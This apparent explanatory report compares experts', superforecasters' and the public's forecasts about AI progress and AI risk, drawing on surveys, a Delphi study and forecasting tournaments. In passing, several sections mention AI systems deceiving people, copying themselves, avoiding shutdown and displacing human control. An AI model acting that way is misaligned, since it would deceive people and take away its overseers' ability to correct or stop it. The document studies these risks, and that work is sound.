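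The most convincing check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median risk estimate was also 5 percent. Campaigners for AI safety may well be overrepresented, but they didn't produce the overall median.

Other differences between respondents and non-respondents seem small, and they wouldn't all skew the results in the same direction. Women took part less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment.

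But the check that rules out one problem with the survey raises another, because people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave about the same number as people who had thought about it a great deal. Perhaps 5 percent is what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace replies that someone with a tiny probability in mind would have entered 0 or 1. That seems right, and it makes the 5 percent hard to dismiss as a rounding error, but it is much weaker evidence that these respondents could tell a 5 percent risk from a 2 or 10 percent one.

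Researchers' policy preferences may be firmer than their probability estimates. In a 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so changes of mind probably explain only part of the difference.

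### Twenty-four risks at once

Experts who aren't especially worried about extinction may still expect some kind of catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to have 272 experts rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw the others' responses, and could revise their own. For each risk, they judged how likely different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, were over the next five years.

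The panel thought that if organizations and governments took no new steps against AI risks, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. It put the chance at 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and spreading copies of themselves, and 16.6 percent for competition between developers. The other risks in the top five for severity were weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. Even with practical safeguards, the panel expected five risks to stay above 10 percent, including unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm.

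These numbers are far higher than researchers' extinction estimates because they cover far less extreme events. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is about $12 for each person alive. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10 percent.

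It is also hard to add the risks up. If the 18 were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under every heading, the total could be as low as 21.5 percent. They do overlap to some extent, since an AI that helps someone build a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. So the study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the total danger, and even the comparisons are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, overlaps the one for competition between developers, 12.0 to 21.6 percent.

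### Four months of argument

Participants in the Delphi study saw one another's reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also paid participants to persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

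Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams, argued and revised. Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, and there were prizes for both accuracy and good written reasoning.

Rewarding accuracy is hard when a question resolves in 2100, especially if one possible outcome is human extinction. For questions beyond 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted others' forecasts most accurately scored best. The hope is that thinking carefully about a question is the easiest way to guess what a careful group will conclude, but knowing the group also helps. Superforecasters outscored specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted specialists about equally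 well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who discuss forecasts with each other, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they judge distant risks better.

AI specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The specialists' median was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The superforecasters' median chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13 percent, and the specialists' was roughly four times higher. So the two groups disagreed seriously about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and less about whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone.

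The teams' arguments match this. People with low forecasts pointed out that predictions of AGI had failed before and that current methods might need another breakthrough. They also thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, since an AI would have little reason to hunt down remote communities that couldn't threaten it, such as those among the roughly two million people in the Sahara. People with high forecasts pointed to a decade of rapid progress. They thought an AI might design a pathogen, that armed forces might build AI they didn't understand into their planning, and that companies would hand over control to AI because it was efficient. They also thought that if AI improved suddenly, people might have only a few chances to make it safe.

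A survey after the tournament suggests that superforecasters and specialists disagree about how dangerous AI is, not only about when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and specialists had put it at 2 percent. Both groups then estimated the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070, which most superforecasters thought unlikely. The superforecasters' estimate was 1 percent and the specialists' was 6 percent.

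The two groups agreed more about which risks to prioritize than about how likely those risks were. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. In terms of the updating formula, both had a learning rate close to zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently sifting evidence, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will ever check the forecast. As support, they cite the finding that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated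 how high other people's long-range forecasts were.

The second finding is good evidence of a bias, but the first is weaker. Someone who expects AGI around 2045 and thinks it will probably be hard to control should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Small revisions can also be reasonable if forecasters already know the other side's arguments. The superforecasters could read the surveys of AI researchers before they started, and the specialists had presumably met people who thought extinction was far-fetched.

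Numerical anchoring may also have played a part. Readers of the results noticed that the briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent. The list could have kept specialists close to 5 percent, but it can't by itself explain the gap between them and the superforecasters, who had the same list and ended up far below that figure.

### What each side thought the other had missed

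Some participants complained that few people on their team had argued seriously, so a lack of effort might explain the lack of movement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project. It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other, including on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

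A group concerned about AI risk and a group of skeptics estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

On a log-odds scale, where going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts about as much as going from 10 to 20 percent, the concerned group closed about 5 percent of the gap and the skeptics about 3 percent. In percentage points, the concerned group closed a fifth of the gap and the skeptics almost none, but percentage points are a poor scale for very small probabilities. Some of the concerned group's movement had nothing to do with the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers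 and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Each group understood the other's arguments well enough to summarize them. They also agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The skeptics' median forecast was a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the human population, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance.

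Much of the disagreement was about speed. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450.

The disagreement came from two starting points that eight weeks of discussion didn't change. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they thought the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments too much. That worry is fair, since an argument with five steps that are each 80 percent likely has only a 33 percent chance of every step holding. The concerned group began from the observation that less intelligent species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived, as when large mammals died out after humans reached most continents. They thought slow change in the past offered little reassurance about what would happen once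 something smarter than people existed.

The skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems before they changed their minds. The best shared test was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If the evaluator found none, the concerned group would worry less.

A fairly informative question might concern an event that a concerned participant, who puts the risk at 25 percent, thinks has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If the event happened, the participant's estimate would fall to 6.2 percent, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must for anyone with consistent beliefs. By a similar calculation, the METR question would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7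 points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain until at least 2030, whatever the evaluators found.

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The concerned ones were recruited through staff at the project's funder and through the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk. Their estimates show how far apart thoughtful people can remain, but not how common either view is among experts.

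Several of the skeptics considered their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1 percent risk was high. A headline that puts 20 percent beside 0.12 percent makes the skeptics sound as if they think AI is safe.

### How the forecasts have turned out

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, all of them shorter-term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concern language models' scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth concerns AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

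| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and superforecasters were further off every time. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives a rough measure of how strongly it favors the experts. For the Olympiad result, the ratio is 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts' picture of AI progress. They aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably drove all four. The combined ratio must therefore be well below 65, but the evidence still favors the experts.

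Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. One reason is that both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were usually further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

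Perhaps, then, specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they work on, which turned out to be right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar concern that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend, though both groups beat educated members of the public by a wide margin. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

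Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

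The largest misses were in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. In the December 2024 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median date over 1,000 respondents gave for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and Todd writes that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Even on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave it only a 30 percent chance by 2040.

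Revenue forecasts were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

An audit in October 2026 of forecasts for the end of 2026 is bound to be somewhat lopsided. A forecast that was too low is proved wrong as soon as AI passes the predicted score, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. This doesn't excuse the 2054 date, or the tournament's forecasts, whose fixed deadlines have passed. But it is a reason to expect that forecasts of slow progress will score a bit better later.

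Some forecasts have also been good. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75. They were grading their own work, but still found it too fast. Many people thought the scenario was wild when it came out, but on several measures it has been closer to the actual results than the median expert forecast.

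The typical forecaster was wrong about what AI could do but did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that it hasn't. These results give some support to both sides of the extinction debate. The concerned participants were closer on capabilities, while the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly has held up so far outside the laboratories.

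### From test scores to extinction

In the tournament, the people with the best short-range records disagreed about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The test was weak because few questions had resolved, and many of those were about events that were never likely to happen. It could easily have missed a real link between forecasting skill and beliefs about long-term risks.

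Someone who takes the AI results seriously might conclude that the specialists understand AI progress better. In the post-tournament survey, superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed AGI by 2070, so being wrong about the pace of AI could account for a fourfold increase. The remaining gap, between 1 percent and the specialists' 6 percent, depends on what happens after AGI arrives, such as whether people can control it and whether it could kill everyone. Olympiad scores don't bear directly on those questions.

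Waiting until 2100 wouldn't help much either. If humanity survives the century, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62 percent chance and the specialists 97 percent, so the evidence would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Extinction can happen at most once, and a single event does little to test small probabilities, which is why insurers and weather forecasters check theirs against thousands of cases.

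Better forecasters face the same difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that the open problem is how their performance declines on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question, which concerns how one event would change the chance of another. How AGI would change the chance of extinction is a conditional question about an event with no precedent.

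More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts gave it 9 percent. A yes would be strong evidence for the experts' timelines, and superforecasters would then have to decide how much their low estimates of extinction risk had depended on AGI being far off.

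## Where do the public and experts disagree?

Experts disagree widely among themselves about AI, but as a group they are less worried about it than the public is, even though they tend to expect faster progress and think an AI disaster is more likely. This could be because experts expect AI to do more of almost everything, including harm, while much of the public expects little good from it.

### Who worries more

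For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, researchers put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the summer and fall of 2024. On the growing use of AI in daily life, 51 percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts said they were more concerned than excited. The other answers show where the gap is:

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
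|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI would do a better job than people of driving others around | 19% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about losing human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
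| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

The public and experts worry equally about bias and almost equally about inaccurate information. They disagree most about whether AI will benefit them. A third of the public couldn't say whether AI would help or harm them, compared with 9 percent of the experts. The public also rated AI's current abilities lower than the experts did, which hints at the forecasting gap even though this survey measured attitudes.

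The public and experts have fairly similar levels of distrust. In the same survey, 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 and 55 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. On companies, experts at universities (60 percent) and at private companies (39 percent) differed more from each other than experts overall did from the public.

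In a British comparison, the disagreement is also mainly about benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics poll of UK adults. Nine percent of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. When asked how AI could improve people's lives, 36 percent of the public said it couldn't, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers. But both groups chose the same top three ways AI could make lives worse: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

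The polls were a year apart and the researchers worked in 92 countries, so the exact sizes of the gaps aren't very reliable. But O'Donovan and colleagues checked whether UK-based researchers answered differently and found no substantial difference. A gap between 1 and 36 percent is also hard to explain by the year between the polls.

When researchers were asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. The paper emphasizes this result as a corrective to the attention that risk gets. The result is some evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't measure the probability they assign to catastrophe. A researcher who puts extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent, like the median respondent to Grace's survey, might well name misinformation because it is already happening. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which for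 many people is the same worry as existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Bao and colleagues, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a public sample by how much risk and benefit they perceived. The largest group of scientists, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. Skeptics of AI made up 25.3 percent of the public and 9.5 percent of scientists. This suggests that experts who disagree with worried members of the public typically see the risks too, but think AI is worth having anyway.

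Of these studies, one from Aachen in Germany comes closest to measuring expectation and worry together. For *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to regard humans as a threat. They had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rate a random 15 of them. People used six-point scales to rate how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and how positive it would be overall. Experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky, more useful and more positive than the public did. Each scenario got only about 25 expert ratings (119 × 15 ÷ 71), so the overall pattern is more reliable than comparisons on single scenarios.

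Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each counted toward a person's overall judgment. Risk had half the weight of benefit among the public and a third among experts. If the risk rating for a scenario rose by three points, a member of the public would need to see 1.5 more points of benefit to judge it as favorably as before, and an expert would need to see one more. Experts therefore discounted risk more, but benefit mattered more than risk to both groups, so a person who sees little benefit in AI will rate it badly even if they think it fairly safe.

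### Who expects more

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is the best source for comparing forecasts because it gives experts and the public the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The first three rounds included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer five or six questions about once a month and write down their reasons.

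Unlike pollsters who ask whether someone is concerned, the Institute gives background data with each question and sets rules beforehand for deciding what happened. For quantities, it also asks for a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, to learn how sure people are. It also pays prizes for accuracy.

The Institute recruited its public sample mostly from people who had worked hard on its earlier projects on the survey platform CloudResearch Connect, then weighted their answers to match the US population on age, income, education, party and other characteristics. Weighting can't fully correct the sample, though, because the median participant spends 29 minutes per survey on topics like the revenue share of AI-discovered drugs, and people willing to do that are unusual at any age or income.

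In the 2025 rounds, 68 forecasts were clearly connected to AI progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 percent of them, more in 21 percent, and statistically the same in the rest. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent. On FrontierMath, experts expected a score of 75 percent by 2030 and the public expected 50 percent. Models had beaten both scores by September 2026, so the public's forecast was further off.

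Expert and public forecasts overlap a lot, despite these differences between medians. Murphy and colleagues' figures imply that if you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would expect faster progress about 58 times out of 100, ignoring ties, compared with 50 if the two groups' forecasts were distributed alike.

The 2026 rounds have produced the most striking gaps. The table gives each group's median for an AI-caused harm event, defined below, and for the first AI model to manage software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more, succeeding 80 percent of the time. It adds two longer-standing questions from 2025, where superforecasters don't always side with experts:

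| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Year AI manages 8-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share of sales from newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered ones, 2040 | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |

The public's forecast that AI will handle 8-hour tasks by 2037 implies much slower progress than its own short-run forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened that survey in April 2026, AI could do tasks that take a human expert up to 1.5 hours, with 80 percent success. The median member of the public expected this to double to 3 hours by the end of the year, close to the experts' 3.4. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only another 1.4 doublings, but the public allowed roughly ten years for them. Experts allowed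 three or four years for the 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours to 8, and superforecasters allowed one or two years. All three groups therefore expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, and the public expected the sharpest slowdown. The medians for the two questions could come from different people, but a gap this size probably reflects how people think about the long run.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the evaluation group METR posts its measurements, doesn't settle whether AI has passed the 8-hour mark. METR last updated the page in May 2026, when it added the model that scored 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success. In November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that public models could now handle tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set, but at 50 percent success.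 It also reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Two rough estimates of the current 80 percent horizon differ on whether it has reached 8 hours. If it has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it reached 8 hours around the start of October. The other estimate uses the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. When METR added the May model, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that the model's 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours, or about five times its 80 percent horizon. Applying that ratio to the current 50 percent horizon of 27 hours gives an 80 percent horizon of around 5 hours, which would put the 8-hour mark in early 2027. METR's published numbers therefore don't confirm that AI has passed the mark. On either estimate, though, all three groups named a date that is too late, the public by about a decade.

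The harm question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). To count, an event driven by AI has to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives about a 31 percent chance by 2035 for experts (0.62 × 0.5) and 35 percent for superforecasters. Superforecasters therefore think this kind of disaster is about as likely by 2035 as the public thinks it is by 2050.

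### Jobs

Employment is the clearest case where the public worries more than experts but predicts smaller effects. In Pew's survey, the public was more than twice as likely as AI experts to be highly concerned about job losses. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. One question was about the US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

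The median member of the public and the median AI professional both forecast labor force participation of 60.0 percent in 2050, while the median economist forecast 58.3 percent. When Karger and colleagues told everyone to assume rapid progress, meaning that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the forecasts fell to 57.7 percent for the public, 55.0 for economists and 54 for AI professionals. Of the three groups, the public says it is most afraid of AI taking jobs, but it expects the fewest people to leave the labor force if progress is rapid.

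People can worry about AI's effect on jobs without expecting labor force participation to fall. Someone who loses a good job and takes a bad one is still in the labor force. A person can also fear for their own job while expecting national employment to hold up. Pew's question about concern captures both fears, which the participation rate doesn't measure.

Assuming rapid progress, the public forecast annual GDP growth of 4.5 percent by the late 2040s, between the forecasts of economists (3.5 percent) and AI professionals (5.3 percent). Whether the public expects more growth than experts do can therefore depend on which experts a researcher includes. Karger and colleagues also found that the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

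### Older surveys found the reverse

Before LEAP, surveys usually found that the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. In GovAI's 2018 survey, published by Zhang and Dafoe in 2019, the median American gave a 54 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. AI researchers in Grace's first survey, in 2016, gave a 50 percent chance by around 2061. In 2023, the median respondent to the AIMS survey, by Anthis and colleagues, expected sentient AI within five years.

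Vague or mismatched terms explain a lot of this disagreement. In the GovAI survey, machines only had to beat the median human, while in Grace's they had to beat human workers at every task, so researchers would have given a later date even if they had agreed with the public about everything. The AIMS forecasts were about sentience, which is a different property, and one in five American adults told the same researchers that some AI systems were already sentient. People who think sentient AI already exists, or nearly does, make the median forecast earlier, whatever they expect from AI research.

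But the older pattern partly remains, even with careful definitions. LEAP's participants divided 100 percent among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The public gave the rapid scenario 26 percent, and experts gave it 23 percent. When Karger and colleagues used a similar question, the public gave rapid progress 18.1 percent and economists gave it 14.0 percent.

One explanation is that people who don't know much about three options will spread their probability fairly evenly among them, which raises the probability they give the least likely one. In Karger and colleagues' data, the public's split was 41, 41 and 18 percent and the economists' was 39, 47 and 14, so the public was a little closer to even. A similar habit would explain the median of 54 percent in 2018, which is about what you'd get from people who had no idea of the answer. If so, the older surveys show that people were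 unsure rather than that they expected AGI within a decade.

The gap between the public and experts also depends on the forecast date. In 2025, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 2.5 percent of sales from newly approved drugs by 2027, while experts expected 1.6 percent. For 2030, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable, and for 2040 the public's was much lower. On this question, at least, the public expected slower growth than experts did, so surveys about the next two years and the next fifteen could correctly report opposite gaps.

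### Why worry and forecasts come apart

The split between worry and forecasts also appears within LEAP, so different samples can't be the main explanation. LEAP's public respondents expect slower progress and fewer disasters, but they are also the least optimistic of its three groups. In spring 2026, 42.0 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters.

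Gender explains a small part of the gap between experts and the public in attitude surveys, because men are more excited about AI than women and most AI experts are men. In Pew's data, 53 percent of male experts and 30 percent of female experts were more excited than concerned. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 42 percent instead of 47, which would have reduced the 36-point gap with the public by 5 points. Among women alone, experts were still four times as likely as the public to be more excited than concerned.

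Ideology is another possible explanation for the disagreement. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 percent of LEAP's first expert respondents but only 14 percent of the experts the Institute invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for this, the headline results hardly changed.

"Risk" can mean the chance of a harmful event or the chance that AI will be bad for the country overall. Among LEAP's three groups, the public thinks it most likely that AI will kill fifty people or do $100 billion in damage, followed by experts and then superforecasters. The public is also the most optimistic about AI's effect on the country, with the other two groups in the same order.

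This makes sense if both answers depend on a belief about how much AI will matter. Cars bring large benefits but also kill people every day, so someone who thinks AI will be about as important as cars should expect benefits and accidents on that scale. Someone who thinks AI will remain a minor annoyance in customer service should expect neither. LEAP measured this belief directly. In 2025, experts gave a 63 percent chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as consequential as electricity or the automobile, and the public gave 43 percent.

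The public also expected AI to make less difference in medicine than experts did. In summer 2026 the panel estimated how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but its two forecasts were closer together.

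On this account, the worried public and the calm experts disagree mainly about benefits. People who expect large benefits may accept a larger chance of harm than people who expect none. The public's low expectations of benefit could come from news coverage, personal experience or a general dislike of the companies involved.

The account doesn't explain why the public worries more than experts about losing human connection. The two groups made similar forecasts in LEAP, where 68.4 percent of experts and 66.7 percent of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. But experts were less worried in Pew's survey. The gap seems to reflect a difference in values, or in whose relationships each group was picturing.

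In the September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The median member of LEAP's public gives a 35 percent chance that AI causes an event that kills at least fifty people by 2050. Destroying humanity would count as such an event, so that person's estimate for it by 2050 can't be higher than 35 percent and is presumably far lower. Both answers are possible if people use "moderate" loosely or were thinking of a date long after 2050.

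### What each side thinks the other believes

O'Donovan and colleagues hypothesized that AI researchers' opinions would differ markedly from the public's. They were right about benefits, but the gap on harms was smaller than they expected. If people who study attitudes to science for a living overestimated the gap, AI researchers probably do too.

Some AI researchers think the public misunderstands AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5.4 percent named other people's poor understanding of AI as their biggest worry about it, more than named existential risk. One complained that people fail to see that current AI isn't intelligent. The complaint has some merit, since many Americans think AI is already sentient. But the public may underestimate AI's competence. When Pew asked people whether AI would outperform professionals at a list of jobs, the share who said yes ranged from 10 percent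 for parole decisions to 26 percent for medical diagnosis.

The public's beliefs about experts are harder to find, but LEAP's question about rapid progress contains some, because it asked what the panelists would say in 2030 about how fast AI had moved. Read literally, the public's 26 percent and the experts' 23 percent are both forecasts of expert opinion in 2030, so the public expects experts to be slightly more impressed by AI than experts themselves expect to be. The reporting of this question drew criticism, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

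## How much do the answers depend on the question?

When the probabilities are very small, the answers depend heavily on the question. One group of Americans lowered its estimate of extinction risk about 750,000-fold when researchers changed how they asked for it. The dates that AI researchers give for advanced AI also shift by decades with the wording. There is only indirect evidence on whether experts' extinction estimates are as sensitive to the question.

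### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Alongside its tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 US college graduates about the same dangers. When asked for percentages, the median graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2 percent. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the Institute first showed people ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

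The ratios between the two sets of answers are:

- any cause: 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000
- AI: 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

Taken literally, the later answers are strange. A constant risk of 1 in 15 million over the 78 years to 2100 would mean about one extinction every 1.2 billion years, and would make human extinction less likely than a given newborn becoming president. But 5 percent is strange too, since most of the respondents had never estimated this risk before, and many probably had no definite probability in mind until someone asked for one.

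The Institute changed the unit and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered. The unit could matter because people mostly see percentages in rain and election forecasts, and "1 in X" in lotteries. Percentages also make tiny numbers awkward to write. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 15 million has to type 0.0000067 percent, and anyone who uses only whole numbers can't go below 1 percent without saying that extinction is impossible.

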